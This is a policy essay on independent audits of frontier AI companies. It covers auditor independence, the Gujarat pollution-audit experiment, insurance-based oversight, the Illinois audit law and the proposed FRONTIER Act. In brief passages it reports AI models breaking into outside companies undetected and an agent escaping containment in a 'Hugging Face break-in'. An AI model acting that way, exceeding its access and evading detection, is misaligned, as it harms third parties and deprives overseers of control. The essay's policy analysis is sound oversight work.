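Few organisations can audit an AI company's safety. Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies, such as the British and American AI institutes. Several of the private evaluators focus on one kind of risk. Accounting firms, law firms and security testers could supply people for parts of an audit, but it would still need people who understand the models.

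*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and a small group of philanthropists, companies and governments funds them. Developers fund some of the evaluators they use. This is a rough measure of how much outsiders do now, because the count leaves out undisclosed work and treats a quick test and a long study alike.

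Budgets are modest too. Miles Brundage launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it needed to pay 14 staff for two years, according to AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Some of the money came from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. AVERI won't add much auditing capacity itself. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as closer to a think tank, with plans for a few pilot audits.

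The shortage of auditors is serious but not hopeless. If the five leading developers each released four models a year, and each release kept four auditors busy for three months, the work would need 20 full-time auditors. But those 20 would have to include experts in biology, hacking and machine learning whom the developers would also like to hire, and AAL-3 would take many more. Computing adds to the cost. METR's team used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models in six days, as much as an entire AAL-1 audit might cost by the January estimate. Audits of large groups of agents could cost much more than that estimate suggests.

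### Auditing without a settled standard

Some critics think outside audits are premature because an auditor needs something to audit against. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made this argument at a panel in December 2026. He said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards, and he suggested drawing on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

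Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Without them, two competent auditors could examine the same company and disagree, and the company could choose the more lenient one.

They reply that auditors can start with existing standards: the company's own framework, the laws that apply to it and the better practices of its competitors. These are enough to answer many useful questions of fact, such as whether staff ran a test before release, whether the published score matches the internal one and whether the tested model is the one on sale. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has also published a first standard, AEF-1. It sets rules for evaluators' work, including their access, independence and freedom to choose methods, but does not settle how much risk is acceptable.

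Waiting to start audits would deprive the people who write the standards of early experience to work from. But a detailed checklist written too early could teach companies just to pass it. One proposal is for governments to set the level of risk they will accept and leave private bodies to find ways of staying below it.

The objection is strongest against adequacy assessments and weakest against compliance audits. Someone with public authority would still have to decide whether blocking 99% of requests for help with a deadly virus is good enough.

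## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even with an official standard to apply, an auditor may hesitate to report that a company has failed it. In most industries the company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. If the San Francisco company's auditor finds that the safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests instead of 99%, the company can hire someone else next year. The company never has to ask for a false report, because auditors who want the work will notice which competitors keep getting hired.

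This conflict of interest exists however many clients an auditor has, but it is worse when there are few. Some assessors are also tied to AI companies because they used to work at them and still own shares they cannot yet sell (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) distinguishes four grades of auditor independence. In the first and lowest, a company reviews itself. In the second, a separate team does the review but answers to the same managers. In the third, the company pays a separate organisation to do it. In the fourth, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, most outside audits of algorithms are still at the third grade.

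Brundage and colleagues recommend audit fees that do not depend on the result, a public register of conflicts of interest, a waiting period before auditors can join a company they audited, and limits on auditors selling other services to the companies they audit. These rules would help, but companies could still choose their auditors. An experiment in India tested what happens when companies cannot choose.

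### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing a plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for inaccurate reports.

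Regulators, auditors and factory owners agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of these under new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

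1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

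Near the end, the engineers also re-checked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in the air, but the re-checks found that 59% were above it. The false readings were usually just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
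| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false passes, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that were not paying them, so the improvement did not come just from better auditors joining the new scheme.

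About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

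The evidence on reporting is stronger than the evidence on pollution. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers also introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one mattered, but reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. Over a longer period, the engineers doing the re-checks might have started colluding with auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

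### What carries over to AI

The result for auditors is the most relevant to AI. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which are common proposals for AI audits, but auditors still wrote false reports when plants chose and paid them. The result for plants matters too, because an honest audit of an AI company will change little if nobody acts on a bad finding.

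Random re-checks could also work for AI. An auditor who falsifies ten results wouldn't know which results a second team will re-check. If the team re-checks each result with a 20% probability, the chance that it re-checks at least one of the falsified results is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

Two honest AI evaluators may get different results, whereas two engineers measuring the same chimney should get similar numbers. METR's own estimates for Anthropic varied widely with the method. If pay depended on agreement with a second team, an auditor might lose money for finding a danger that the second team missed. Paying auditors for accuracy would work better for factual questions, such as whether staff ran a test before the release.

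The second team also needs different tools from the first. If each team has a 10% chance of missing a fault and their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If both use the same AI model to read the records, their errors may be correlated, and with a correlation of 0.5, both miss the fault 5.5% of the time.

Random assignment would also have to change for AI. Forty-two audit firms worked in the experiment's first year, and any of them could measure smoke. AI has far fewer auditors, and their expertise varies, so a lottery might assign biologists to test a model's hacking skills. New auditors would also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. A regulator could draw from a short list of qualified teams and keep each in place for a few years.

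The gain might be smaller in AI, at least at first. Some of Gujarat's auditors were selling paperwork rather than real audits, whereas METR, which Anthropic invited but did not pay, criticised the company in public. But if a law required every developer to pay for an audit, demand for cheap, lenient audits would grow.

### Rating agencies, Boeing and Enron

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies and banks that sold bonds usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this arrangement. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency, the team that monitored complex debt products judged them more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by bond sellers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more when the seller-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.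 For AI, this suggests watching how much each client is worth to an auditor, as well as who pays.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees had the access and expertise that AI auditors often lack, but Boeing paid them. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) draws on a peer-reviewed study by Herkert and colleagues to argue that the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded. Government inspectors had repeatedly warned about this before the crashes. A regulator that delegates its work still needs enough money and skilled staff to check the results.

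Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for it. The next year, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put auditors of US public companies under a private non-profit overseer, which decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the requirement. The overseer can catch bad auditors, but companies still choose and pay their auditors, who therefore still have a reason to please them. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

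### Four ways to appoint an AI auditor

| Design | Who can dismiss the auditor | Who bears the cost of an error | How companies could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company picks and pays | The company | The public; the auditor may lose its reputation | The auditor is lenient to keep the contract |
| Company picks from a licensed list | The company; the state can also revoke the licence | The public; the auditor may lose its licence | Companies move to the most lenient licensed auditor |
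| Regulator assigns and a levy pays | The regulator | The public; the auditor may lose future work | Companies lobby the regulator or offer its staff jobs |
| Insurer assesses | The insurer, although the company can change insurers | The insurer up to the policy limit, and the public beyond it | Insurers lower their standards to win business |

If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the audit can start quickly, without a new law or agency. OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint would let developers hire their own auditors, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Anthropic's proposal includes licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator. Fathom is a non-profit that promotes licensed verifiers, so it is not a neutral judge of the two proposals.

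A list of licensed auditors keeps out incompetent ones, but a company can still look for the most lenient auditor on it. Auditors will also need staff who understand frontier models, and many people who do have worked for developers. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping people who recently left the industry off an auditor's board, and limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. Such a limit would make it harder for auditors to find qualified staff while experts are so scarce.

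A levy comes closest to the Gujarat experiment. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay assessors and rotate them after a set period. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million by their estimate.

A levy on all computing spending would be fairer than one on capital spending, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. At its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending, Anthropic would pay about $20 million a year, enough for several of the audits Brundage and colleagues call AAL-2. The payments should also be compulsory, since a company that can stop contributing after a harsh report still has influence over the auditor.

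A regulator that assigns auditors could misuse that power. Officials may have their own reasons to punish a developer, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows, and could do so by sending it a hostile auditor. A lottery among qualified teams would make both favouritism and revenge harder. Levy-funded assignment has the best experimental support of the four designs, although the experiments involved factories, not AI companies.

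### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want licensed private bodies to do much more than audit. They first described "regulatory markets" in 2019, in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020).

They start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI. Industry standards bodies have more of that skill, but they make value judgments, such as what counts as discrimination, without answering to voters.

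Their solution splits the work between governments and private regulators. A government sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Each company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke licences.

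In theory, private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, because all of them would have to achieve the outcome set by the government. The prospect of profit would attract engineers and investors to build better testing tools. A government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated. A regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments through one set of tests.

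For the risk of biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark imagine a group of experts that licenses firms to attack models to find weaknesses. The firms' work would have to give high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" means and revise it as methods improve.

The theory works best when a government can count the outcomes. Car accidents happen often enough that a lax regulator's clients would soon stand out, but AI catastrophes are much rarer. If one regulator keeps the risk of a catastrophe among its clients at 1 in 1,000 a year and a lax competitor allows 1 in 100, their chances of going ten years without a catastrophe are 99% and 90%. The government would probably see no catastrophes under either regulator in that time.

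The government would then have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes the expertise it lacked. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical staff of their own. They also say competition between regulators could fail if only two or three companies make a particular kind of AI, and not many more than that build frontier models. Even Fathom thinks a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones for catastrophic risks.

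Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, are more optimistic about expertise. They say existing evaluators, cybersecurity companies and big audit firms already have much of what is needed, but a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation is missing. Guaranteed demand would probably attract more people, but training them would take time.

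### Letting insurers do the checking

Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks licensed verifiers would repeat the mistake of the rating agencies. His essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that to spot a lenient verifier, a government would need much of the expertise that verifiers are supposed to provide. He would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others.

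The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer would then examine the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and set a price, charging more if the developer was hard to inspect. It could require stronger containment during tests as a condition of cover, and it would reassess the risk if the developer started a new frontier training run or decided to publish a model's weights. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it.

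Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers who needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn. The victims of an AI cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer, so its customers put less pressure on it to be careful.

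Insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company has less reason to avoid accidents when it knows someone else will pay. Insurers reduce this by making the client pay part of each loss and by monitoring its behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who accepted monitoring in return for possible discounts. They were already safer than average and became 30% safer still.

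*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how insurance can backfire because insurers want to reduce claims, which is not quite the same as reducing harm. After cyberattacks, for example, insurers have sometimes provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This avoided creating evidence of negligence, but it also kept the company from learning what had gone wrong. Cristian Trout proposes disclosure rules and liability that does not depend on proving negligence. He works for a company that insures AI risks, although it did not fund his research.

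An insurer also pays only for harm that someone discovers and traces to its client. In summer 2026, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody detected the break-ins at the time.

Insurers would need auditors too. They often cannot see which models their clients use or whether the promised safeguards exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such things. Making insurers responsible would give the experts a different employer, one with a reason to want the truth, but it would not increase the number of experts.

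### Losses too large to insure

Insurers traditionally ask whether losses happen by chance, whether their likelihood and size can be estimated, and whether the worst case is limited. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies similar criteria to AI. Ordinary AI losses can meet them, and some insurers already cover chatbot errors, for example. It is much harder for catastrophic losses to meet them.

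An insurer that covers a million drivers, each with a 5% chance of a $10,000 claim in a year, expects to pay $500 million. If the accidents are independent, the actual total will rarely differ from that by more than 1%, so the insurer can charge each driver a little over $500 and be fairly sure of having enough to cover the claims.

Suppose five AI developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, or $1 billion per developer. The insurer pays nothing in 95% of years, but when one developer causes the damage, it owes $100 billion, which is twenty years of premiums. If all five developers use the same flawed method and fail together, the expected loss is still $5 billion a year, but the insurer owes $500 billion when they fail.

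Insurers have withdrawn from markets after much smaller losses. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for AI mistakes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

A policy limit makes insurance possible but weakens the insurer's reason to study the worst cases. If a disaster has probability p and causes damage L, and the policy pays at most K, the insurer's expected cost is

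p × min(L, K)

If a disaster has a 1% probability and the policy limit is $10 billion, the insurer's expected payout is $100 million whether the disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, so the premium does not reflect the difference.

Weil accepts that for extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, and he wants public oversight of those risks to continue. Under his proposal, insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones. Courts could award punitive damages after near misses, based on the catastrophe that almost happened.

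He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses reduce the extreme risks, because a worse disaster could involve the same containment failures as the Hugging Face break-in. That is plausible for escaped agents but less convincing for the San Francisco company's virus safeguards, which might prevent no claims for years and then fail once, causing enormous damage.

Trout wants a mandate that focuses on catastrophes rather than routine accidents, since customers and markets already punish many ordinary faults. With enough money at risk, he argues, insurers would invest in modelling and inspection. His best evidence comes from nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation. That was roughly right, while a government report estimated one in 20,000. AI changes much faster than reactors do, and Trout accepts that this makes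 pricing harder, but stress-testing an AI model is also much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant.

Of the several ways to raise more money, Trout favours a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Its members would have a reason to watch one another, and none could control the board alone. But as a group they would still choose and pay their own examiner, and all of them might prefer faster releases. A captive, an insurer owned by the one company it insures, would be worse because it provides almost no outside check.

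Under shared residual liability (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025), each developer would pay for part of the damage from a catastrophe that another developer caused. The US nuclear industry has a similar arrangement. Shared liability would give developers a financial reason to monitor their competitors, but an AI disaster might also ruin the share prices of the companies that had to pay.

The government could cover losses above a certain amount, as it does for terrorism, where a $100 billion annual cap limits total payouts. Taxpayers would then bear much of the risk of extreme losses, which is a good reason for the government to choose the auditor. Trout (2024) proposed charging developers a fee for each large training run, based on the run's risk. Part of such a fee could pay for auditors that a regulator assigns, and private insurers could use the same auditors' reports to price coverage for smaller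 losses.

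## Laws that require private audits

Illinois lawmakers chose a simpler system, in which large developers must hire an outside auditor but can choose which one. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The act is the first state law to require yearly audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that California and New York have no equivalent requirement. At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

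A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationwide and add a deeper check for the largest companies. As introduced, it would also stop states from running their own audit systems.

### The audit in Illinois

The audit rule in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The San Francisco company, with its $2 billion in revenue, would be covered and would have to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

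The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the central section of the Act. That section sets much the same duties as California's law, including following a published framework and not making false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out.

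All of this is a compliance audit against the company's own framework, so a company that sets a threshold of 70% on the virus test could pass as easily as one that sets 40%.

The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to interview staff or test the model may have to negotiate for permission.

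Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether free use of a developer's models would count. Auditors don't need a licence, and companies don't have to change auditors but can replace one after a harsh report. Gujarat's old rules for pollution audits were stricter, and auditors there still wrote false reports.

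The audit report goes to the company. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask to see the report, but the company may keep its redactions, which it must explain where it can.

Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company breaks the law if it does not get an audit or fails to follow its own framework, but a critical audit report is not itself a violation.

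Virginia has also passed a law on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI developers under a government licence. The law places no requirements on anyone outside government, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### Two tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill began as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have required every developer with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors, who would have reported every six months. The audit requirement would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*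 (2026). The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Trahan's office, argues that private verifiers are more agile than a federal regulator.

They then split the draft into separate bills and, on 23 July, introduced the part on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has no expiry date and reserves licensed verifiers for the biggest companies.

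| | Illinois audit | Federal compliance audit | Federal IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $500 million last year | Over $50 million in 36 months | Over $5 billion in 36 months |
| AI spending | No test | At least $1 billion in 36 months | At least $10 billion in 36 months |
| Question | Did the company meet its duties under the Act? | Did it follow its framework? | Does the framework, with the company's practices, keep risk acceptable? |
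| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Auditor | Any competent outsider | Any competent outsider | A body licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day | $1 million a day |

The San Francisco company would probably need only the compliance audit, since its revenue was $2 billion last year and is unlikely to total $5 billion over three years. Its auditor would have a right to see staff and systems as well as documents, which is an improvement on the Illinois law. But nobody outside the company would have to judge whether its threshold was safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are big enough to need both checks.

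A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, even in the lower tier, and might use that power to rule out a 70% threshold. The Under Secretary could also raise the bill's thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. So if better methods let a company train a dangerous model for $500 million, Congress would have to amend the law to require an audit.

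The rest of the bill largely follows the state laws on frameworks, transparency reports and internal use, but its definition of an incident is wider. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of the model would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI might therefore have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

### One finding, from the verifier to the government

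Suppose the rival whose framework allows a virus-test score of up to 70% is large enough to need an IVO. Its new model scores 45%. The IVO decides that a model with this score already gives novices too much help, and recommends lowering the threshold to 40% and using stronger filters.

- **Day 0:** The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time.
- **Day 14:** The company has to tell the IVO in writing what it has done about the recommendations or plans to do.
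- **Day 21:** The IVO must give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- **Day 30:** The company owes the Under Secretary a report that includes the opinion. It must also have published a summary and a redacted copy of the original assessment.

The bill's best feature is that officials and the company would receive the report on the same day, and nobody could redact the officials' copy. When METR assessed Anthropic and OpenAI, no official had a right to either full report.

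If the IVO concludes that an earlier finding no longer holds, it must send a further report within seven days rather than wait six months. The company and the IVO then exchange replies within three weeks. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to check a finding. The wording seems to allow officials to use a different IVO for this, so they could copy the surprise re-checks that worked in Gujarat.

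The company can keep selling the model throughout. If it replies that it disagrees and will leave the threshold at 70%, and the IVO calls that response inadequate, the company passes the IVO's opinion on to the Under Secretary. The bill sets no further step. A company can be liable for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access, missing a deadline or lying in a report, but not for ignoring a recommendation. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write regulations on when corrective action is mandatory, which could fill this gap, but it doesn't set a fine for breaking them.

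The fines are large enough to make companies take part. A developer that refused to hire an IVO for a year could owe $365 million. That is more than the $300 million that the company hiding a bad result gains from an early release in the invented example.

### Emergency orders

If the IVO decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

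The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after warning the company and giving it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger was too urgent, the Secretary could issue the order without warning. The order would take effect on delivery, and the company would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The order would lapse seven days after that ruling, or after 45 days at the latest. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable if the danger continued.

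Courts could review a final order, but could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. So a company might lose 45 days of sales before a judge looked at the evidence. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". If this means that a catastrophe must be about to happen, an order might come too late to help. If it means only that the risk must exist now, a model with a 1% chance each year of helping to cause a disaster might qualify, and the Secretary could act against many frontier models. A court would probably have to decide which reading is correct.

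The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect developers from improvised bans. The bill might not have prevented the halt to the launch of Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, because officials could have argued that they were acting on cybersecurity concerns, not on imminent catastrophic risk.

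### Would the verifiers be strict?

The company would still choose its IVO and could replace it. The Under Secretary would have to license only bodies that had shown their independence from the AI industry, and write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. Those rules would determine whether an IVO could also sell consulting to the company it assessed, or stay with it for twenty years.

The bill discourages leniency mainly by threatening the IVO's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models that the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had reported the fault and recommended adequate fixes. This gives an IVO a good reason to report problems, but it could also lead a nervous IVO to list every weakness it could imagine, making the important ones harder to find. Since catastrophes are rare, officials would usually have to redo part of an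 assessment to find out that it was bad.

The standard itself is generous. The bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. It doesn't prescribe a formula, but the simplest reading is that a model passes when

B > pL

Here B is the expected benefit, p is the chance of a catastrophe and L is the damage it would do. Suppose a model is worth $60 billion a year to society and has a 1% annual chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion a year, so the model passes. An equally dangerous model worth $40 billion a year would fail. A company could therefore justify more danger by making its product more useful.

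The first company also would not have to buy a $100 million filter that halved the chance of catastrophe, even though the filter would prevent an expected $25 billion in damage a year. The model already passes, and the IVO only has to recommend what is necessary to pass.

Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle. Drug regulators do it, and a rule that ignored benefits might block a model that speeds up medical research. But a patient who risks a drug's side effects may also be cured by it, while a virus engineered with a model's help could kill people who never used the model. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, probably using figures from the company that wants to sell the model.

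The bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct by the IVO caused the harm. If an IVO knowingly approved a dangerous model and the model caused $10 billion in property damage but no injuries, the property owners could recover nothing from the IVO.

Without some protection from liability, there might be no IVOs. A firm that charges $1 million for an assessment would lose money on average if it had more than a 0.1% chance of owing $1 billion. But a cap on damages, or liability only for gross negligence, would protect IVOs while still putting more than their licences at risk. The bill is almost the opposite of Weil's proposal, under which whoever judges the risk would pay for mistakes.

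The company would redact the public version of the assessment, but only as far as reasonably necessary. If federal officials or a participating state attorney general thought it had removed too much, the Under Secretary would review the redactions within 30 days. The bill is less clear about the yearly compliance audit. One provision gives officials only a redacted copy of the audit report, but another requires companies to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

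Finally, there may be too few IVOs. The largest developers would not have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the first licence came at the end of that year, the first assessment might not arrive until the middle of 2029. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one. Congress's auditors would review the market each year, which would at least make a shortage public.

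### What developers and their critics want

The large developers accept outside audits in principle. Six AI companies promised them in the White House agreement of September 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, counts third-party auditing among the ideas that both developers and safety advocates support. The disagreement is over who controls the auditor, and OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer hire its own.

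Anthropic's position is less clear. Fathom describes a proposal with licensing and pooled funding. But on 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

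In an emergency, the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop the model first and defend the decision later. Requiring a judge's approval would protect a developer from an official with a grudge, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon, but it would also leave a dangerous model running while the court considered the case. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

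Fathom promotes licensed verifiers, but its doubts about using competing ones for catastrophic risks apply to the FRONTIER Act too.

Most published criticism concerns the June draft, and much of it is about the loss of state laws rather than the audits. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called restricting states "a generational mistake", and that the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, also objected. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill that overrode fewer state laws and gave federal officials somewhat more power would be an excellent first step.

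### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on subjects it regulates. Supporters of preemption have had little success with AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

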